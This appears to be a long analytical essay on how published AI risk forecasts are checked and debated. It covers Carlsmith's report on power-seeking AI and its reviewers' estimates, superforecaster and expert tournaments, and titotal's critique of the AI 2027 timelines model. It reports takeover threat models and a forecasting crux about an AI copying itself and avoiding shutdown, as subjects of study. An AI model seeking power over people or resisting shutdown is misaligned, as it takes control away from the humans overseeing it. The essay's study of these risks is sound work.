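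Elizabeth thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but is grateful that Dweck described the experiments precisely enough for critics to say exactly where they disagreed. She contrasts this with health authorities, who claimed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, without giving a justification, that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. A researcher later spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the figure, probably to studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most infections. People can also fake legibility. Elizabeth describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with exact, well-cited figures about neurons but become vague about how the pill is supposed to work, a flaw that a reader would miss by checking only the citations.

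The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, replied with an example from the board game Go. AlphaGo combines a search through possible moves, which it could display as a sequence of positions, with a neural network that rates how promising a position is. The rating reflects a huge number of past games and can't be traced back to particular ones. Kulveit thinks human experts work in much the same way, often reaching a conclusion by trained intuition and then producing a presentable argument for it. Refuting the argument does not change the expert's mind, because the conclusion never depended on it. Kulveit warns that a strong norm of legibility encourages arguments of this kind, made after the fact. It can also weaken the thinking of experts who follow it, much as a Go grandmaster would play worse if restricted to the moves that are easiest to justify. Some experts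 may also drop a sound intuition because the weak argument they gave for it was refuted.

He wants people to say where their intuitions come from. In his example, someone doubts that teaching a colleague a productivity system will help. Asked why, the doubter could cite a couple of weak studies and back down when challenged. It would be better to say that the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred similar people on courses, and that such feelings have been right more than half the time. Kokotajlo defends his own intuition in a similar way, and readers can check what he predicted over the past decade.

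Kulveit applies his argument to AI, saying that when the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about AI safety, the real difference is often one of taste. He compares a newcomer to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position, except that the researchers cannot settle it by playing each other. A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* objected that the comparison overstates the AI researchers' expertise. Grandmasters have trained their intuition on the results of many games, and novices can verify their wins, whereas researchers have had few such results to train their intuitions about advanced AI. Kulveit answered that outsiders can look at past research and at who made good arguments first, but conceded that this is harder than looking up a player's record.

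For long-range forecasts, the commenter's objection is stronger than Kulveit's case for trusting unexplained judgement, which works better for short-range forecasts, where results arrive within months. Elizabeth largely agreed with Kulveit but distinguished between audiences. With close friends she is happy to spend months on hunches that nobody can justify, but when she writes for strangers she relies heavily on legibility and track record. She is wary of people who answer criticism of their reasoning by appealing to their intuition and track record, then answer criticism of their track record by insisting that critics engage with the argument. People who publish forecasts write for strangers, so her stricter standard applies to them.

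### Who does the checking?

Even the easiest checks take time. titotal planned to ignore *AI 2027* until its predictions failed, and started a critique only because the scenario kept spreading. The critique, written in spare time, covered one of the five research supplements, included about a dozen original graphs and was almost as long as the text it criticised. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Nguyen describes the public as "both inexpert and rushed", and the more experts open their work to the public, the less time people have for each of them. He also points out that economists' spreadsheets on a public server are available only in a minimal sense if only other economists can use them. One reader told the AI Futures Project that even asking an AI to explain the project's model in simpler terms seemed like too much effort. The forecasters replied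 that they had aimed the model at a narrower audience than *AI 2027*.

A work can also look easier to check than it is. When Elizabeth read the political scientist James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* in 2019, she expected it to be the easiest book she had ever checked, because Scott labelled his sources, claims and conclusions so helpfully. When she tried to check it two years later, she found that he had not defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters, even though the book is about the earliest states.

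Most readers do not test a forecast themselves and trust that someone else has. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on Goldman's ratio, which compares how likely people would be to endorse the forecast if it were right with how likely they would be if it were wrong. People who share a forecast without checking it would have shared it just as readily if it had been wrong, so their support adds no evidence, however many of them there are. An endorsement from someone who opened the code adds some evidence, because that person had a chance of finding a mistake there. The forecasters reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027*, but some of those reviewers saw only parts of it, and a general reviewer of the story may never have looked at the simulation.

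Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, suggests that novices can trace a line of trust from fields they can judge to fields they cannot. They trust engineers because bridges stay up, the engineers trust materials scientists, and the materials scientists trust physicists. Readers of a forecast could similarly trust a physicist about the code, an economist about the growth equations and a machine learning researcher about the parameters. They would then depend on people whose work they cannot follow, and would need to know which parts each person examined. In titotal's case this is easy, because titotal states that the critique covers only the timelines code and its write-up, not the rest of *AI 2027*.

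## Do readers who see the same argument reach the same number?

Open Philanthropy asked people from several fields to read Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and give a probability for each step of its argument. Most of their answers are public. If publishing an argument lets readers judge it on its merits, careful readers of the same text should reach similar probabilities, or at least be able to see where they disagree.

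### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the chance that what he calls APS systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it. These are AIs that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities together.

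| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
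| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit the premises exactly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He published the report in April 2021 and added a note in May 2022 raising his total to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed.

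### Twelve invited reviewers

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the reviews that Open Philanthropy asked for and was allowed to publish. The table shows the reviewers' percentages for each premise, ordered from the most worried reviewer to the least.

| Reviewer | Background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Head of an AI safety institute | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for 4–6 together | – | – | >77 |
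| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecaster, later of *AI 2027* | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | Superforecaster, later of *AI 2027* | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | *Author* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
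| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics graduate | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
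| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Unclear writing does not explain the gap. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but argued that 5% was much too low. Garfinkel found it clearer than almost all other writing on the subject and thought it treated the arguments on both sides fairly, but his total was nearly 200 times lower than Soares's.

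Background predicts the totals only loosely. The three highest came from people who worked on AI risk or forecasting, but Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave one of the lowest, and the four philosophers' totals ranged from 12% to nearly zero.

The premises do show why people disagree. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, so a survey that collected only totals would have shown them agreeing, but their reasons were nearly opposite. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070 but thought that major failures would be very likely if people deployed dangerous ones. The engineer was almost sure that the systems were coming and gave major failures only a 10% chance. If APS systems were certain to be possible by 2070, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, above Carlsmith's 8% on the same assumption, while the engineer's would stay below 3%.

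Answers ranged from 10% or lower to 95% or higher on timelines and on each of the two premises about failure and disempowerment. Thorstad's extreme total comes mostly from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where his estimates are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's. People disagreed much less about incentives, which ten of the eleven who answered gave at least 50%.

### The shape of the argument

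Several reviewers objected to multiplying six numbers. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the total. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and even at 90% each they multiply to only 53%. Forecasters may also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, and so treat connected events as independent. Kokotajlo raised this concern, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and his own answers illustrate it. His six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

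Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for humanity to lose control. Soares and Lifland thought the argument should instead ask how many must go right for humanity to keep control. In that version, multiplying several uncertain steps makes survival look unlikely. A commenter on the report's forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, made the related point that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none, which seemed to them "an awful lot of confidence".

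Carlsmith had anticipated this problem. In an appendix he cut the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, and he restated the argument in terms of things going well. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also replied that a single direct guess can hide how many things have to happen.

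Reviewers may also have been estimating the probability of slightly different events. Garfinkel was unsure exactly what would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and asked about economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which computer copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith answered that a takeover that happened through voluntary trade, but that most people would have rejected on reflection, was an edge case under his definitions. He had warned in the report that people who disagreed about a premise might be interpreting it differently.

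### The superforecasters' reviews

In September 2022, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, asked 21 of them to judge the same six premises. It classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the work. The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. The 21 last updated their answers in May 2023. The figures below are medians in percent and exclude blank or unclear answers.

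| Premise | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters, AI experts (alone) | Other superforecasters (alone) | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 80 |
| 2. Incentives | 80 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40 | 58 | 65 | 40 | 58 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65 | 65 | 14 | 40 | 25 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40 | 50 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
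| 6. Catastrophe | 95 | 85 | 20 | 95 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 3 | 0.15 | about 0.4 | 1 |

In the May 2023 figures, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their estimates imply a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build such systems and will find safe ones much harder to make, against his 21%. But they were much more confident that society would contain the danger. Their implied probability for the last three premises was about fifty times lower than his, with disempowerment alone accounting for a factor of eight.

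Knowledge of AI did not bring the superforecasters closer to Carlsmith's estimate. Those classed as experts were more confident than the others that APS systems were coming and less confident that failures would be severe, but both groups' median overall estimates were below half a percent. The groups differed most on whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which the experts doubted and the others mostly accepted. Each group had only about ten people, so a few different answers could change these medians substantially.

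As with Kokotajlo, some totals do not follow from the premises. One of the AI experts gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but an overall figure of 15%, perhaps because they counted other routes to catastrophe. Another forecaster's total appears as "20% or around 0%". The final figures were an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Both could be right, since the terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap.

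Carlsmith responded in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He moved only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower figures than his. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which he regarded as largely a matter of ethics.

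He also suggested that much may depend on how heavily people weigh each consideration, rather than on which considerations they have noticed, which would count against his own reliance on arguments. Weights are harder to argue about, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging them. If so, a superforecaster's number could reflect information that the written explanation leaves out, much as Kulveit argued about experts' intuitions.

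### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The reviewers mostly worked alone, so they might have converged if they had argued with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a larger scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various risks took part over four months, with four stages of discussion. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

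The two groups ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about near-term developments. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but it happened sooner than either group predicted.

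People dispute how much participants tried to persuade each other. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that people outside the tournament overestimated the effort behind its forecasts. Another, Peter McCluskey, had forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

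### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set out to test that explanation by getting much more time from fewer people. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 participants who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

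The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. The skeptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with somebody from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

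| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political reaction to AI that spring, soon after GPT-4 was released. Only one mentioned learning something about the evidence, specifically how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

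Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply failed to understand each other, since each side summarised the other's arguments well. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* doubted this. The concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of that position left this out. Soares and Lifland had made the same point about Carlsmith's premises, so a central part of the concerned group's case may have been left out both times.

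The search for cruxes had modest results. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides agreed more than one might guess about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

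Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species appeared. The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Making every step explicit, as Carlsmith's report does, will not make a long argument more convincing to readers who distrust such arguments.

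The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study provides little evidence about how far an undecided reader would move, and it had only 22 participants. It is still strong evidence that seeing each other's reasoning, even with time and moderators to help, does not bring committed and capable people to agree on this question. One commenter on the institute's summary thought that the concerned group relied on arguments with many steps because people who predict a break with history need a more elaborate case. Another replied that this was probably true, but that an argument which fails to move smart people with good forecasting records is too weak to overcome a sensible suspicion of long, complicated arguments about the future. Both views are reasonable, but neither can settle which group is right.

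Forecasters agree on some questions about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, such as one with $100 billion of damage. Harm of this kind is much closer to past experience than extinction is, so the two groups may have agreed without any persuasion.

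### Would explicit models have helped?

A co-founder of FutureSearch, which provided some of the outside estimates for *AI 2027*, blamed the lack of convergence on the kind of reasoning people exchanged. Participants in the adversarial collaboration averaged 55 hours on 38 questions, about an hour and a half per question, and produced mostly prose. The co-founder searched the report of about 150 pages for the well-known quantitative models and found two references, both to a podcast on which Davidson had appeared. The co-founder was willing to bet that participants would have converged more if they had worked from models like Davidson's or Carlsmith's, in which a reader can change a fact or a number and see how the conclusion changes. FutureSearch sells forecasts built around readable reasons and models, so its founders have an interest in this being true.

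The responses to Carlsmith's report are evidence against the strong version of the claim. His invited reviewers and the superforecasters all had the same explicit model, and most of them gave a value for every premise, yet their overall estimates were very far apart. The model did help identify where they differed. The claim may hold better for models whose inputs people can measure. Someone who disputes Davidson's figures for computing costs can look them up, but nobody can look up the chance that a misaligned AI would overpower humanity.

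The co-founder's other example partly supports this reading. In 2019 Alexander ran a contest in which pairs of people with opposing views wrote a joint summary of the evidence on a controversial question, and four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. One of those four pairs wrote about whether eating less slows ageing, which researchers have studied in experiments. The pairs that failed to agree included one on abortion and one on whether spiritual experiences are scientifically valid. But a pair did agree about the economic effects of automation, so agreement on forecasts about AI may also be possible.

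Some people who work on AI risk have a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters' reasons were poor. Critics who had talked to superforecasters about AI reported hearing mainly that new technologies rarely cause extinction, and little about what might make AI different. One said Good Judgment's summary of the arguments on high-impact failures was obviously crazy. A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus recalled that many professional forecasters knew almost none of the arguments for worrying about AI and showed no interest in learning them.

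Others answered that superforecasters might know the arguments and reject them, and that it is partly circular to dismiss people because their reasons seem bad by one's own view of AI. This makes it harder to use the published reasons to decide whom to believe. But 17 of the 21 superforecasters let Good Judgment publish their 2022 reviews, so readers can judge whether the complaint is fair to them.

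### Invited review and peer review

The reviews of Carlsmith's report serve some of the same purposes as peer review at a journal, but different people hold the power. A journal editor chooses the referees, usually hides their names from the author and can reject the paper. Readers normally see only the final version, not the dispute that shaped it. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, chose his reviewers, none of whom could stop the report from appearing. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form they filled in, said that Open Philanthropy would by default share their answers with Carlsmith to improve the next version, and that they could email anything they preferred to keep from him. They could also contact him with questions by email or phone while they read.

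In return, readers can see the objections in full alongside Carlsmith's replies, and can learn that one reviewer thought his total was more than 200,000 times too high. A journal that published the paper despite that objection would probably not have disclosed it. The record is still incomplete because reviewers could withhold their comments. An academic economist who studies AI did so, which left no public review from a professional economist on a question that depends heavily on incentives.

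The weakness of invited review is that a writer who ignores an objection risks only embarrassment. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for the claim that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek power, and Garfinkel found the same part of Carlsmith's report least convincing. A referee could have made publication depend on a better argument. Carlsmith could answer, revise or leave the point standing, and readers had to judge whether his answer was good enough. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists the report with Cotra's under "policy reports", separately from academic papers. The economist Tyler Cowen has more bluntly urged people who predict that AI will destroy humanity to submit models for peer review instead of relying on blog posts and "long stacked arguments".

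Carlsmith defends his numbers on the grounds that they convey his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. The twelve reviews support the second point. No referee could have told him whether 40% was the right figure for disempowerment, but one might have required him to define disempowerment more precisely before anyone put a number on it. One kind of review can also follow the other. The adversarial collaboration went through journal review after the institute had released its own report, and appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

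## What did outsiders find when they opened the AI 2027 timelines model?

Carlsmith's reviewers could dispute his probabilities but had no code to run. The *AI 2027* timelines model came with its code, so anyone who doubted the forecast could change an input and see the effect on the date. titotal did this for the June 2025 critique and found mistakes that moved the forecast by months, as well as an assumption that did much to determine the date in advance.

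### The model of April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic set a demanding definition of a superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They used two methods to forecast when such a coder would arrive.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches each forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder. It then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models may be better than the public ones METR tests. Their preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed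 to close a series of gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling very large codebases and working without ready-made tests.

With Lifland's numbers, the first method gave a median of 2027 and the second gave 2028. His all-things-considered median was 2030. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who used only the second method, got 2032.

In both methods, each run of the simulation uses one of three growth curves for the time horizon, chosen at random. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic put this at 4.5 months, between the seven months that METR found for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months it found from 2024 onwards. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and on the subexponential curve it takes 10% more. Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic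 gave them 50% and 40%.

### A curve with a deadline

The write-up described the superexponential curve in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. Let T0 be the first doubling time (4.5 months), α the reduction at each step (0.1), and r = 1 − α (0.9). The second doubling takes T0 × r, the third takes T0 × r², and so on, so the total time T for n doublings is

T = T0 (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

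Multiply both sides by r, subtract the result from the original, and all the middle terms cancel. This leaves T(1 − r) = T0(1 − rⁿ), and therefore

T = T0 (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Because rⁿ is always above zero, T is always less than T0 / (1 − r), or T0/α. With the model's numbers, that limit is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon of an AI on this curve doubles infinitely many times in less than four years. Halfway through that period, its time horizon is about 24 hours. After 37 months it is about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, and after 44 months it is more than nine million years of work. The equation breaks down after 45 months, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

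The limit, T0/α, does not depend on the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder, so changing either one cannot move the date past it. The table compares the two main curves, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic's month and a half) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
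| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland's ten years) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve and about eight months on the superexponential curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times less than METR's measurement, delays it by more than 13 years on the exponential curve but again by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. This is why the most likely date in the Reddit user's simulation from 15 nanoseconds was still the middle of 2026.

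These calculations leave out the model's separate adjustment for AI speeding up AI research, which makes every date earlier. The AI Futures Project later ran the simpler method in full with Lifland's median values and got a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one.

A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledged, but the results depended heavily on α. Lifland and Jurkovic gave T0 an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the limit between 25 and 90 months. They fixed α at exactly 10% in every run and did not explain the choice. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months and Lifland's ten-year threshold would take 51 months to reach. At 15%, the limit would be 30 months and the threshold would take 28. Uncertainty about α was therefore about as important as uncertainty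 about T0.

They also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes despite the error bars on METR's graph, but this matters much less. If the true figure was 30 minutes, the date comes forward by 4.5 months on the exponential curve and by less than one month on the superexponential curve.

In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the older model had been crude in its choice of α, and that 0.9 had simply seemed "roughly reasonable" as the value of r.

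### The evidence for the curve

The forecasters gave several arguments for superexponential growth, but one of them supported the opposite conclusion. They wrote that AI companies used to wait about seven months between finishing a model and releasing it, and now waited about one, and they took this as a reason to expect a superexponential trend. If two models come out a year apart, the first after a seven-month wait and the second after one month, the company finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument after titotal pointed this out.

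Another argument was that time horizons had recently been doubling faster. titotal replied that many curves fit a recent speed-up, and fitted two of them to METR's 11 data points to illustrate this. One was the superexponential curve, with a best-fitting α of about 8.4%. The other also grew faster than an exponential but did not reach infinity at a finite date. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fit the data almost equally well. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

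titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. One assumed that the faster growth since 2024 was the new normal, another that progress would soon level off, and another was METR's own simple trend. They put the superhuman coder anywhere between the middle of 2026 and never. titotal endorsed none of them. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog, so the two sides agreed that METR's data could not settle the matter.

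### Errors in the code and the presentation

Some of titotal's best results came from running the model backwards. The simulation multiplies the pace of progress by a speed-up from AI, which starts at about 1.1 and rises as the superhuman coder approaches. If the formula is right, it should also give sensible values for the past. For 2022 it gave about 0.6, which would make progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

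titotal blamed an unjustified equation. The forecasters traced most of the problem to a coding mistake. They had meant to interpolate the part of the speed-up above 1, and the code interpolated the whole number. In their example the speed-up is 1.1 today and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, and halfway between the two it should be about 1.9. The code gave about 3.1. Correcting this moved the model's median back by about nine months. Someone with no knowledge of AI research could have found this error, provided they thought to ask what the model implied about the past.

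The model applied the same allowance for AI speed-ups to all three curves, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than an exponential. Readers could not have guessed this from the curve's name, and the forecasters agreed to make it clear.

The preferred method had a different problem, a mismatch between the write-up and the simulation code. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and projected that AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, sometime in 2026. titotal looked for this calculation in the code and found no function that used the RE-Bench data. The simulation drew its dates from ranges that each forecaster had entered. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland explained that the fitted curve had "informed" these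 ranges, but a reader of the write-up would have assumed that it produced them.

titotal got something wrong here too. The critique originally said that the write-up had left out this parameter entirely, and called that a falsehood. In fact the ranges were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal added a correction, apologised for the word and kept the narrower complaint that the write-up implied the fitted curve went into the simulation. A related objection was also weak. titotal had let a computer choose the ceiling for RE-Bench, and it chose one close to the best score so far, which would mean that AI had nearly stopped improving on the test. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that solutions scoring about 1.0 already existed, so a ceiling of about half that made no sense.

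The most widely seen error was in a graph. The *AI 2027* website showed a curve bending upwards through METR's data towards a superhuman coder. Scott Alexander shared a version of it as the prediction of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo posted that a new model's result was consistent with it. According to titotal, the website's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The latest data point was at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two oldest models were missing. More seriously, the published code did not produce the curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. He then plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph did not represent them. New results that matched the published curve therefore did not test the forecast.

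### What the forecasters conceded, and what they did not

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in public soon afterwards. They accepted the points about the graph and the argument from release dates, and agreed that RE-Bench, partly a leftover from a version that predated METR's time horizons, perhaps did not belong in the model. They paid titotal $500 from their bounty for finding mistakes. But they still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their model was the "least bad" one available, and they challenged others to build a better one. They also defended estimating important factors without data, since the alternative was to leave those factors out.

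The forecasters did not at first expect the critique to move their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* eventually gave the figures. After the forecasters addressed the mistakes and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of their own, Lifland's median on the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine of the 27 months came from fixing the interpolation bug, the only direct fix to a mistake that titotal had pointed out. Johnson also received $500.

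The project regarded a change of this size as normal in a young field, and gave Davidson's takeoff model as another example. Correcting badly mistaken parameters in that model moved its median from around 2040 to around 2030. The comparison is fair, but it also means that either model would have misled readers by years in its first year. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast did better than his model. He had put it at 2030, partly because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he did not know about, and that allowance turned out to be about as large as the correction.

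The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal was not against toy models, but objected to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people deciding whether to spend years and a great deal of money on law school cannot avoid assuming something about when AI will transform the job market, even if they never write down a number. He added that calling the future extremely uncertain does not settle the decision, because an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years would imply a very different choice from a 10% chance before graduation.

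The project said that combining intuition with modelling was better than using intuition alone, and it listed reasoning transparency among its reasons for publishing. It argued that readers should be able to see where an estimate came from even if the model was flawed, and that critics such as titotal could then help to improve it. The record supports the claim about critics. The defence that the model was the "least bad" available is weaker, because the best of very few models may still deserve little weight, and *AI 2027* reached many people who had no way of knowing whether this one did.

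The project still defended the superexponential curve. It admitted that its original argument was underdeveloped, but now thought it should have given this kind of growth more than a 45% chance. Its main argument was that some future AI will be better than humans at tasks of every length. Because no task would be long enough to make such an AI start failing, its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI gets there with a finite amount of computing power and better software, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The project added that long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes. An AI that can do a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to do a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may take many separate skills.

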